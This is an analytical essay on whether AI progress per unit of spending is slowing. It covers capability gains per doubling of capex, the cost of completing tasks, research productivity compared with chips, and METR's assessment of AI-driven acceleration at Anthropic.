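Capability has grown more per doubling of spending with reasoning models than with non-reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* reports that five hyperscalers' capex has grown by about 70% a year since that release, whether new finance leases are included or only cash payments are counted. At that rate, capex doubles 0.77 times a year. The ECI has grown by 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 points a year for reasoning models, which works out to 7.8 and 18.3 points per doubling of capex.

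The ratio correctly shows that money started to buy more capability, but it would have risen even if returns on the older method, pre-training on more text, had been falling. An analyst who wants to know whether returns on a particular method are falling needs a ratio for that method alone, which requires spending data that developers do not publish.

The year after a new method appears is also likely to look bad. At the end of 2024, the best non-reasoning model was Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 135.2. Without reasoning models, the gain for 2024 would have been 9.0 points, or 13.9 per doubling instead of 25.5. Compared with 13.9, 2025 was a good year. Most of its apparent decline is because it had no second jump like the one from reasoning models in 2024.

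#### A rise in chip prices

Spending is price times quantity, so doublings in spending equal doublings in quantity plus doublings in price. Suppose a company buys 50% more computing power than the year before and frontier capability rises by ten points. At constant prices, that is 17.1 points per doubling of spending. If prices instead rise by 20%, spending grows by 80% and the gain per doubling falls by 31%, to 11.8 points.

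*Hyperscalers Hit $700 Billion in 2026 AI Spending Plans* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Meta raised its 2026 capex guidance to $125–145 billion and cited higher costs for components and data centres. A good price index would let analysts subtract the effect of such price rises, and the elasticity is unaffected by them. Higher prices may still slow progress later if developers respond by buying less, but that would be a slowdown in inputs.

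#### Compute moved from research to customers

Suppose a developer doubles its computing power but cuts the share that goes to research from 60% to 45%. Its research compute grows by only 50%, or 0.58 doublings. If each doubling of research compute is worth 15 points, the model improves by 8.8 points, so the gain per doubling of total compute falls from 15 points to 8.8. A slowdown warning based on this drop would be only half right, because capability is growing more slowly relative to spending, but moving the chips back to research would restore the old rate.

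The elasticity avoids this problem only if the developer protects its research as a whole. If it takes chips from experiments to keep its final training run growing, *C* rises as before but methods improve more slowly, so the elasticity falls.

A similar problem affects companies with several businesses. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, accounted for 64% of Amazon's capex in 2024 and increased its own capex from $24.8 billion to $53.3 billion that year, according to Fitzgerald. That is 1.1 doublings, compared with 0.7 for the big four's total capex. If the other companies' cloud spending grew as fast as AWS's, the ratio for 2024 would be about 15, and the decline in 2025 would disappear again.

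### Compute or better methods

All three ratios attribute every gain to money or compute. The natural remedy is to estimate the contribution of better methods separately. Suppose that methods add *a* points a year and each doubling of spending adds *b*:

$$F_t - F_{t-1} = a + b \,\log_2(S_t / S_{t-1})$$

Fitting this equation to the three usable years in the Vanguard table gives a *b* of about −10, which would mean that doubling spending makes the best model about ten points worse. The 90% interval for *b* runs from −87 to +66. Estimating two unknowns from three observations leaves only one degree of freedom for estimating the error, and the year with the biggest gain happened to have the slowest growth in spending, which pulls *b* down.

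More years of data would help little if compute kept growing at the same rate. If training compute grows fivefold (2.3 doublings) and the frontier rises by 14 points every year, each doubling could be worth 6.0 points with methods contributing nothing, or 2.6 points with methods contributing 8 points a year. Both accounts fit every year perfectly, so even a century of such data would not separate them. They differ only when compute growth changes. If compute went through half as many doublings a year, the frontier would gain 7 points a year under the first account and 11 under the second.

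An analyst therefore needs a period when compute growth changed but methods did not. The best candidate is the drop in the growth of chip sales, from sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold afterwards. But the first reasoning models arrived in September 2024, about when one would expect that drop to start affecting new models.

Compute and methods also influence each other. Better methods depend partly on compute for experiments, and developers buy more compute when a new method looks promising. A regression would then count part of the gain from the new method as a return on compute.

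Data on individual models are more promising than yearly totals, because models released in the same month can differ a hundredfold in training compute. Ho and colleagues used their capability scores to estimate the rate of algorithmic improvement and reported results consistent with earlier work. But outsiders lack reliable compute figures for the newest closed models, which are the ones that matter for an early warning.

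### Computing power and labour over five decades

Another way round the problem is to take the effect of compute from somewhere else. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, do this with a production function, an equation that economists use to relate output to the capital and labour that produce it:

$$Y_t = A_t K_t^{\alpha} L_t^{1-\alpha}$$

*Y* is AI research output, *K* is the stock of computing power, *L* is the number of workers and *A* is productivity, which covers everything else that affects output. The exponent *α* is the elasticity of output with respect to computing power. The exponents on *K* and *L* add up to one, so doubling both inputs doubles output.

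Douglas and Verstyuk built *K* by dividing each year's American investment in computers by the price of computing speed, then adding up the results and subtracting depreciation. Nearly all the growth in *K* comes from falling prices. For *L*, they used the number of computer systems analysts and computer scientists working in the United States.

They measured output in six ways: AI papers, AI patents, chess programs' ratings, a language-modelling test, an image-recognition test, and an index of their own. The index draws on 8,858 pairings of a task with a dataset. It rises when a model beats the record on a pairing, with more weight for pairings that many models have attempted. It also rises when researchers introduce new pairings. It can therefore keep rising after individual tests saturate.

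Douglas and Verstyuk set *α* using a textbook result that, in competitive markets, labour's exponent equals its share of income. Pay made up about 80% of value added in American scientific research and development services in 2017, which leaves 0.20 for *α*. They did not estimate *α* from these data because, as they explain in a footnote, managers adjust their inputs when productivity changes, which biases a simple regression. They fitted only the average level of *A* for each measure of output.

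An *α* of 0.20 implies that doubling the stock of computing power alone raises output by 15%, while doubling the workforce alone raises it by 74%. The same value would also explain why papers and patents doubled only every ten years while computing power doubled roughly every two.

The equation fits papers and patents well, with R² values of 0.88 and 0.93, and the benchmarks less well, at 0.66 to 0.79. These values are weaker evidence than they look, because any two series that rise steadily for decades will fit each other closely and the benchmark series have as few as nine observations. Douglas and Verstyuk's main alternative to the equation, that output doubles every two years, is also easy to outperform.

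Output on the benchmarks grew much faster than the equation predicts, doubling every 2.5 to 3 years. Douglas and Verstyuk suspect the cause is their assumption that AI uses a constant share of all computing power. They note that Nvidia's revenue rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. Other researchers found that the compute used to train milestone models doubled every six months over that period. With an *α* of 0.20, that growth alone would double output every 2.5 years, close to what the benchmarks show. This is a reasonable correction, but because AI's share of computing power isn't measured, a fall in that share could equally well be used to explain slow progress.

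The value of *α* is also doubtful for today's developers. Value added leaves out whatever a company buys from other companies, so computing power that OpenAI rents from Microsoft would not count as capital. Douglas and Verstyuk cite scaling laws as support for their value, because the exponents are similar, at about 0.05 to 0.15. They concede that the two need not match, since a scaling law describes one kind of model on one task.

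The equation has a poor record as an early warning on the only kind of event that could test it. AI research went through two "winters", periods when ideas stalled and funding fell, in 1974–1980 and from 1987 into the 1990s. Douglas and Verstyuk report that neither looks like an outlier in their framework. The winters may have hurt funding and reputations more than the output of papers and patents. If not, the equation failed to detect the two best-known slowdowns in the field's history.

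## The cost of completing a task

Developers can raise a finished model's scores by letting it compute for longer on each question, as reasoning models do, but capex and training compute don't measure this. If returns on training weakened, a developer could keep scores rising by allowing longer and longer reasoning, and a chart of scores against training compute wouldn't show the decline. The extra cost would appear only when someone used the model, so the cost of running models might reveal the decline.

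In late 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run a high-effort version of its o3 model on the ARC-AGI puzzles, according to *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026).

### Three measures of price

Three different figures go by the name of "the price of AI":

- The price per token is what a provider charges for a model to read or write one token. Providers usually quote it per million tokens.
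- The price of fixed performance is the lowest cost at which any available model reaches a chosen score.
- The cost of a frontier run is what it costs to run the best-scoring model on the same questions.

The cost of a run is the price per token times the number of tokens it uses. In an invented example, the best model's price per token and the price of fixed performance both fall within a year, while the cost of a frontier run rises.

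| Model | Price per million tokens | Tokens per question | Cost per question | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, year 1 | $10 | 10,000 | $0.10 | 60% |
| Cheapest model to reach 60%, year 2 | $2 | 5,000 | $0.01 | 60% |
| Best model, year 2 | $5 | 200,000 | $1.00 | 80% |

The best model's price per token halves, and the cost of scoring 60% falls to a tenth of what it was. But the new best model uses 20 times as many tokens as the old one, so running it costs ten times as much.

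To tell whether longer reasoning is masking weaker returns, an analyst also needs to know what the best available model scores in year 2 on the old budget of $0.10. A score of 78% would mean the extra spending hardly mattered, while 61% would mean it accounted for nearly all the progress.

### The price of fixed performance

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of running many models on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest, and SWE-bench Verified. They took token counts from Epoch AI and multiplied them by the lowest prices on archived pages from Artificial Analysis, covering April 2024 to November 2025. Then they fitted

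$$\ln R = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln\!\left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right) + \beta_2 t$$

where *R* is the cost of a run, *s* is the model's score and *t* is time in years. The term in *s*, called the logit, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where scores move slowly. *β*<sub>2</sub> gives the yearly change in cost for a constant score. The main sample leaves out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and cost, since few customers would choose it.

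| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost at a constant score | 90% interval | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| Mock AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 13 |

Gundlach and colleagues put the average fall in the cost of completing a task at five to ten times a year. The coding result is weak because its interval includes the possibility that the cost did not fall. Rates also vary widely around the average. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold.

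Other estimates are higher. Epoch AI had earlier found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and score, but it tracked the price per token and so ignored the longer outputs of newer models. Its later work counts the cost of the whole answer. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds that the cost of a given score falls about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna could do so for $0.0004, according to *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026).

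Costs fall fastest when a capability is new. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that costs in Epoch's data fall about 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter after two years. Over a full year, the first rate would cut costs 75-fold and the second fivefold. Competition may explain part of the early drop, because a developer can charge extra while it is the only one offering a capability.

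#### Prices across the whole market

These studies track the cheapest way to reach a given score. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, examines the wider market, using 21,024 posted prices and a capability scale built from benchmark scores, much as the ECI is. One of Zhu's indexes, which follows the price of each model over time, fell only 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, because developers seldom change the price of an existing model. The other, a hedonic index, uses a regression to estimate how prices change when capability stays constant. It fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. All of that decline came from new models that were more capable than the old ones but cost about as much per token.

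The hedonic estimate depends heavily on the capability scale. Zhu removed six benchmarks whose questions might have leaked into training data. This left the ranking of models almost unchanged, but it cut the estimated yearly fall in price from 53% to 30% when the analysis used one standard correction for errors in the capability scores. Price indexes depend on the distances between models' scores as well as their order. The number of points gained per doubling of spending also depends on those distances, so the same kind of contamination could distort it.

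Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, which is closer to what an early warning needs. The direction of the estimated trend depends on the length of the regression window. The price at constant capability rises at an annual rate of about 120% with seven-month windows, but falls at about 38% with 13-month windows.

This reversal is much less dramatic than it sounds. A series can start only when its first window has filled, so the seven-month estimate covers September 2025 to July 2026, while the 13-month estimate covers only March to July 2026. Over those four months, the fall is about 15%. Both estimates are also very uncertain. The 95% interval runs from a 15% fall to a 475% rise for the seven-month version, and from a 77% fall to an 86% rise for the 13-month version.

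Artificial Analysis counted each model's tokens only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply those counts to earlier months. The series therefore cannot show a model using more tokens over time. In the revised paper of November 2026, Zhu withdrew the first version's finding on completed tasks, which is not evidence that the cost of completing a task rose or fell.

Even an accurate price index would not measure the developer's costs. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's margin rose from −94% in 2024 to about 40% in 2025, so its costs fell from $1.94 to about $0.60 per dollar of revenue. That drop of more than two-thirds could have happened without any change in its posted prices.

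### What a fixed budget buys

While older capabilities became cheaper, the best models became more expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of a frontier run rose by a factor of three to 18 a year, depending on the benchmark, because models were larger and reasoned for longer. The estimates are rough because the data include only seven record-setting models for GPQA Diamond and five for each of the other benchmarks.

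To see how much progress came from the extra spending, they fitted scores against time twice, first without cost and then with cost as a variable. The second fit estimates how fast scores would have risen at a constant cost per run. The table gives the yearly rise in the logit of the score for the models in the main sample, which offered the best value, and for the record-setters alone.

| Benchmark | Best value, cost ignored | Best value, cost constant | Record-setters, cost ignored | Record-setters, cost constant |
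|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 1.30 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.10 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Mock AIME | 2.60 | 2.20 | 2.50 | 3.30 |

Among the best-value models, progress on GPQA Diamond is about half as fast when cost is held constant. A year of progress would raise a score of 50% to 79% if cost is ignored, but only to 66% at constant cost. Gundlach and colleagues also found that models below a given cost had stopped improving much on this benchmark by late 2025. These results would be expected if longer reasoning were masking a slowdown.

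The other evidence is less worrying. Cost made much less difference on the coding and mathematics benchmarks, where models on small budgets improved about as fast as models on large ones. Among the models that set records on GPQA Diamond, including cost in the equation did not change the trend. But there were only seven of these models, too few to separate the effect of cost from that of release date, because later models also tended to cost more.

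### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord makes a stronger case that longer reasoning accounts for most of the recent gains. He compares Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5, which he assumes was its starting point. He first estimates what the reasoning model would score if it used no more tokens than the older model. He credits the improvement at equal token use to reinforcement learning and the rest to longer reasoning.

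| Benchmark | Points from reinforcement learning at equal length | Points from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The longer answers used up to 30 times as many tokens. Reinforcement learning still mattered, because it taught the model to use the extra tokens well. But most of the improvement depended on those tokens, which added to the cost of every answer.

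These results seem to conflict with those of Gundlach and colleagues, who found that cost explained little of the progress on the same mathematics benchmark. The likely reason is that Ord compares two models released a few months apart, while the other study follows many models over 20 months. Longer reasoning can raise scores sharply, and later models can then reach the same scores cheaply. On the mock AIME, Gundlach and colleagues found that a $0.10 run could match an earlier $1.00 run after only about three months.

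#### How much compute each method needs

A developer could avoid the extra cost per answer if more reinforcement learning made models better without longer reasoning. Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that this would take far too much compute. His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. They show that using 100 times as much inference compute raises the score on AIME from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raises it only from about 33% to 66%.

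The second line is about half as steep, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take about 10,000 times the compute, instead of 100 times. A later OpenAI chart fits this estimate fairly well. Scores rose from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning compute increased 10,000-fold from the start of o1's training to the end of o3's.

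Ord then compares both methods with pre-training, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much compute as the last. Earlier research suggests that matching one of these steps through inference takes about 1,000 times as much compute. Reinforcement learning would then need about 1,000,000 times as much, because it takes twice as many tenfold increases as inference. The early increases added little to the total cost of training because they started from so little. Ord thinks that o3's tenfold increase over o1 might have added only about 9%. In November 2025 he expected one or two more tenfold increases before reinforcement learning became too expensive to scale further, leaving longer reasoning as the main way to turn compute into better results.

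Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questions how much these charts can show, because outsiders are reading slopes from a few points on axes without numbers. That objection is only partly right, because Ord also reproduces a version with relative amounts of compute. The more serious objection is that better training methods can make the line steeper. In one experiment that Epoch cites, the line for a newer method was more than twice as steep as the line for an older one, though at a much smaller scale.

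The conclusion is very sensitive to that slope. If the slope doubled, reinforcement learning would need 100 times the compute for the same gain, as inference does. Epoch thinks OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient when it was a small part of training costs, and that the methods have probably improved a lot since. Ord's comparison of o3 with GPT-5 does not settle the matter, because OpenAI has not published how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 received. His 10,000-fold figure describes early reasoning models reasonably well but is a poor basis for forecasting later ones.

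### How long the extra cost lasts

Epoch accepts that harder tasks often require longer outputs, and that adding inference compute often improves results more cheaply than adding reinforcement learning. It disagrees with Ord mainly about how long the extra cost lasts. Epoch estimates very roughly that the cost of a given capability falls five- to tenfold a year, so a task that costs $50,000 today might cost $5,000 in a year and $500 in two.

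Epoch's best example comes from FrontierMath. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell threefold, or about fivefold at an annual rate. The saving can come from smaller models that imitate larger ones, from shorter reasoning, and from cheaper hardware. Epoch warns that these smaller models tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses, and that models below a certain size may not be able to handle complex work.

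This is a good answer to the claim that a particular capability will stay expensive, but it does not rule out masking. A developer that wants to set a new record this year has to pay this year's price. If each new record needs ten times as much inference compute as the last, costs at the frontier can keep rising even though every old record becomes cheap to match.

How much that burdens developers depends on how they divide their spending. Ord says they already spend more on running their models than on training them. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI did so in 2024 if only final training runs count as training. If experiments also count, neither OpenAI that year nor Anthropic in 2025 spent more on running models than on training them. A large rise in inference per answer would still be expensive and could take chips away from research.

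### Run costs and the pace of progress

The cost of frontier runs rose steeply between April 2024 and November 2025 while capability growth sped up, and no measured slowdown has followed so far. Epoch AI found that reasoning models drove the acceleration, and longer reasoning also made runs more expensive. Someone who had treated rising run costs as a warning in 2024 would have wrongly predicted a slowdown.

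The weak progress on GPQA Diamond at constant cost, which appeared in data ending in November 2025, is a better candidate for a warning, but it also has a poor record. A halving of growth takes about six months to show up in the ECI, so one that began by early March 2026 should have been visible in September, but the frontier was slightly above its trend line that month. A slowdown could still come after a longer delay. However, GPT-5.6 Luna reached 75% on GPQA Diamond at a very low cost, which suggests that any pause in the improvement of cheap models was short.

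Prices per token also gave a false signal. Zhu's hedonic index did not fall between January and July 2026, while the frontier ECI kept rising. Rising chip rental prices that year may partly explain why token prices stopped falling.

Run costs can also rise because models are doing longer tasks. If a model completes a one-hour task for $2 and its successor completes an eight-hour task for $16, the cost per task has risen eightfold but the cost per hour of human work is unchanged. Epoch therefore notes that run costs should be compared with what a person would charge. The change in task length complicates any warning based on METR's time horizon, which rises only when models complete longer tasks. GPQA Diamond avoids the problem because its questions stay the same.

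Longer reasoning cannot keep raising scores forever, because hiring a person will eventually be cheaper. At the rates that Gundlach and colleagues measured, a frontier task that costs $1 today would cost between $27 and about $5,800 in three years. Most professional work could bear a cost of $27, but $5,800 would rule out a lot of it. An analyst could narrow that range by running the same questions at several fixed budgets every few months and recording the tokens used. If gains slowed at every budget on several benchmarks while the top score kept rising only at higher cost, that would be much better evidence than rising costs alone that longer reasoning was masking a slowdown.

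## Research effort per unit of progress, in chips and in AI

Longer reasoning can mask weaker returns, and so can using more people and experiments to find better methods. Economists have measured declining progress per researcher in many industries, and computer chips are the best-known case.

### The chip record

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by what each of them contributes. That contribution is research productivity:

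$$\text{research productivity} = \frac{\text{growth rate of output}}{\text{effective number of researchers}}$$

Bloom and colleagues calculate the "effective" number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers, rather than by counting people. A laboratory that buys more equipment therefore counts as having more researchers.

For chips, output is the density of transistors, which doubled about every two years, or grew by 41% a year, a pattern known as Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues found that sustaining this growth takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, which means research productivity has fallen by about 94%. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), reporting on an earlier version of the study, gives the decline as 6.8% a year. At that rate, productivity would take 41 years to fall 18-fold.

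Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions whether constant percentage growth is the right standard. It points out that after 25 doublings a chip is about 32 million times as dense as at the start, so it is unsurprising that the next doubling takes more people than the first. If we count transistors added instead of doublings, each researcher now achieves nearly two million times as much as in the early 1970s. As with capability scores, the choice of scale determines whether measured productivity has fallen or risen sharply.

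The decline's value as an early warning depends on how long it came before an actual slowdown. Progress in chips has slowed at least twice. A processor's clock speed, the number of basic steps it takes per second, rose from under a megahertz in the early 1970s to more than three gigahertz in the early 2000s. It almost stopped rising around 2005, because faster chips ran too hot. Growth in transistor density slowed about a decade later. In 2015 Intel acknowledged that each generation of chips was taking about two and a half years instead of two.

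If someone in the early 1970s had decided to issue a warning once research productivity had halved, a decline of 6.8% a year would have triggered it in the early 1980s. That was more than 20 years before clock speeds stalled and more than 30 before Intel's delays, too early for anyone to plan around. The warning would also have had nothing to do with clock speeds, since density kept doubling when they stalled.

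The cost of chip factories was no better as a guide to timing. Under Rock's law, an industry rule of thumb, the cost of a leading factory doubles about every four years. That is a thousandfold increase over four decades, and transistor density kept doubling for nearly all of that period. Conversable Economist (2020) describes each doubling as more expensive and difficult than the last, but this was true for most of the history of Moore's law.

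A sudden steepening of the decline might have been more informative, but an average over four decades can't show one. The average does show that chip companies had to expand their research by about 7% a year just to keep density growing at a constant rate. Slower growth in research would have been a better reason to expect a slowdown than the fall in productivity.

### The return to research in AI

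Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a related measure that suits AI better, the return to research:

$$r = \frac{g_A}{g_R}$$

Here *g*<sub>A</sub> and *g*<sub>R</sub> are the logarithmic growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and research effort. Efficiency doubles when the same result takes half the training compute. An *r* of 1 means that doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency. For chips, with density in place of efficiency, *r* is about 5 because density grew roughly five times as fast as the research effort behind it.

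Research effort in AI has several inputs, so Cunningham and colleagues average their growth rates, weighting each by its share of research spending. They cite estimates that staff at leading developers has grown two- to threefold a year, that the world's AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year, and that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. Weighting staff at one-third and compute at two-thirds gives growth in effort of 2.8- to 3.2-fold a year. They settle on threefold, though total headcount is only a rough measure of the number of researchers, as is the world's stock of chips for the computing power used in experiments.

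The estimates of algorithmic progress that they collect vary much more. The last two columns show the return that each one implies.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | *r* if effort doubles each year | *r* if effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Pre-training, frontier models | 2.5-fold | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Pre-training, earlier estimate | 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 |
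| All methods, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| All methods, higher estimate | 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues also note that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell 700-fold by 2026. That is a 2.5-fold fall per year, near the middle of the table.

The estimates range from 0.4 to 3.3, which is far too wide to detect a one-quarter fall in returns. They differ partly because the higher ones include improvements made after pre-training. But even with a single method, outsiders couldn't calculate *r* for each recent year, because they lack reliable training compute figures for the newest models.

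The ratio is also least reliable when progress speeds up or slows down, because it equals the true return only while algorithmic efficiency grows at a steady rate. If a developer suddenly starts hiring faster, better methods follow with a delay, so *g*<sub>R</sub> rises before *g*<sub>A</sub> does and the ratio falls, which an analyst could easily mistake for a shortage of ideas.

By the original definition, research productivity in AI has fallen very fast. If efficiency and research effort both triple every year, the growth rate stays the same while the number of effective researchers triples, so productivity falls by two-thirds a year. At that rate, the 18-fold decline that took four decades in chips would take less than three years in AI. Yet AI capabilities grew faster in 2024, so even a decline this steep did not indicate an approaching slowdown.

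#### Ideas that need compute

It is also hard to tell how much of this progress comes from new ideas. Analysts usually estimate algorithmic progress by subtracting the effect of compute from the total improvement. That works if a better method helps models of all sizes equally, but newer methods seem to help large models more than small ones.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with a deliberately extreme formula, in which capability equals training compute (*T*) multiplied by the smaller of *T* and algorithmic efficiency (*A*). With *A* at 100 and *T* at 50, capability is 2,500. Doubling *A* changes nothing, while doubling *T* raises capability to 10,000. If compute stopped growing, progress would stop too, even if researchers kept having good ideas. An analyst who subtracted only the usual effect of compute would wrongly conclude that researchers had run out of ideas.

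### AI systems as research labour

Staff and experimental compute no longer account for all research effort, because AI systems now do some of the work. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart showing its median researcher's daily spending on coding agents, AI systems that write and run code on their own. This spending rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. At the August rate, it would total $150,000 per researcher over a working year of 250 days.

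It is harder to establish how much this labour achieves. METR's *Featured Research* summarises a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median answer was that AI tools had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR doubts the effect was that large. Surveys inside AI companies have similar weaknesses. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's staff survey had too small a sample, coarse questions and a framing that could affect the answers.

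Counts of code don't rely on self-reports. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa argues in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* that this implies researchers became more than twice as productive. If they had spent half their time on code and the other half on necessary work that AI couldn't speed up, even instant coding could only have doubled their output of code. An eightfold rise suggests that they could shift towards approaches that use more code. The inference is reasonable, but others at METR disagree with it, and the extra code may go into testing ideas that turn out not to work.

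#### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence comes from METR's investigation at Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR had access to internal benchmark scores, compute figures and records of how fast training methods had improved, and it conducted about 15 interviews. It published its report on 5 November.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Mowshowitz quotes the main measurement behind this conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Growth on Anthropic's own version of the ECI since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

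METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that about 80% of the current acceleration came from using AI, though METR considered this figure very uncertain. By that estimate, if the pace had doubled with AI, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old rate without it. METR also thought that other causes had played a large role in late 2025. Most of AI's contribution came from assisting human researchers rather than working alone.

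Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect in informal polls. Users of its most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. That was double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave these answers little weight because respondents had put little effort into them and because individual speed-ups don't imply an equal speed-up for the whole company.

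Even the lower figure should be treated with some caution. Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI has improved most, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate depends partly on models that Anthropic had not released, and was about 1.7 without the newest of them. Mowshowitz finds the acceleration convincing but accepts that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace.

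Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. METR takes no payment for such work, which makes its judgement more credible.

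### Returns to money and returns to ideas

AI labour can make research spending look more productive even while ideas are getting harder to find. Suppose a developer employs 1,000 researchers and spends $1 million on each, including pay and compute for experiments. A year later it has the same staff, but AI agents let each researcher do the work of three people. The agents cost $150,000 per researcher, and methods improve at twice the old rate.

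| | Before | After | Change in progress per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of progress | 1 | 2 | |
| Spending | $1 billion | $1.15 billion | Up 74% |
| Human researchers | 1,000 | 1,000 | Up 100% |
| Researchers, counting AI labour | 1,000 | 3,000 | Down 33% |

The accounts alone would show that returns had risen by three-quarters, while a count of all the work being done would show that they had fallen by a third. Both measurements are correct, but the accounts don't show that the improvement came from labour becoming much cheaper.

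The difference matters once the agents stop improving. Total research effort then stops growing unless the developer hires more people or buys more agents. If ideas keep getting harder to find, progress slows even if the budget and headcount haven't fallen. The spending measures would have looked most favorable just before the slowdown.

METR's findings suggest that a similar effect could already be changing measures such as points per doubling. If Anthropic's training compute kept growing at its old rate while its capabilities grew 1.9 times as fast, its gain per doubling of training compute also rose 1.9-fold. An analyst without METR's access might conclude that scaling had started to work better. It is unknown whether returns to ideas fell at the same time. They would have fallen steeply if staff really did 12 times as much work for twice the progress, but the polls are too weak to establish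 that.

### How strong the feedback is

Progress would not have to slow if each improvement in AI led to enough additional research. Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong this feedback must be for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in human staff or compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and in simplified notation it requires

$$r \times u \times 6.5 > 1$$

where *u* is the proportional increase in research effort that comes from one more ECI point. The 6.5 comes from Epoch AI's data, in which the ECI rises by about 4.5 points with each doubling of training compute, or 6.5 points with each 2.7-fold increase. They take *r* to be 1, so *u* has to exceed about 15%.

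Their rough estimate of *u*, the gain per ECI point, is 9%. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting a fourfold gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 ECI points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a 9% increase per point compounds to roughly fourfold over 16 points.

With *u* at about 9%, the product is 0.56. One improvement leads to a second that is 56% as large, a third that is about 32% as large, and so on, and together they add up to 2.3 times the original. So feedback that is too weak to sustain itself can still more than double the eventual effect of an advance. METR's finding that progress had roughly doubled is compatible with a product below one.

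The result depends heavily on the disputed estimates of algorithmic progress. If methods improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, *r* is 2.1 and the threshold for *u* drops to about 7%, below 9%. In a METR note with the same title as the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) describe the calibration as very loose and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

A fourfold gain is probably too high, however, and Cunningham and colleagues expect it to overstate the increase in total research effort because labour is only one input. The futurist Naam (2026) uses their model in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* and concludes that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If labour accounts for a third of research effort and AI makes labour two to four times as productive, the product in the formula is between 0.09 and 0.19. The feedback would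 then have to be about 5 to 11 times stronger, which is almost the same range as Naam’s.

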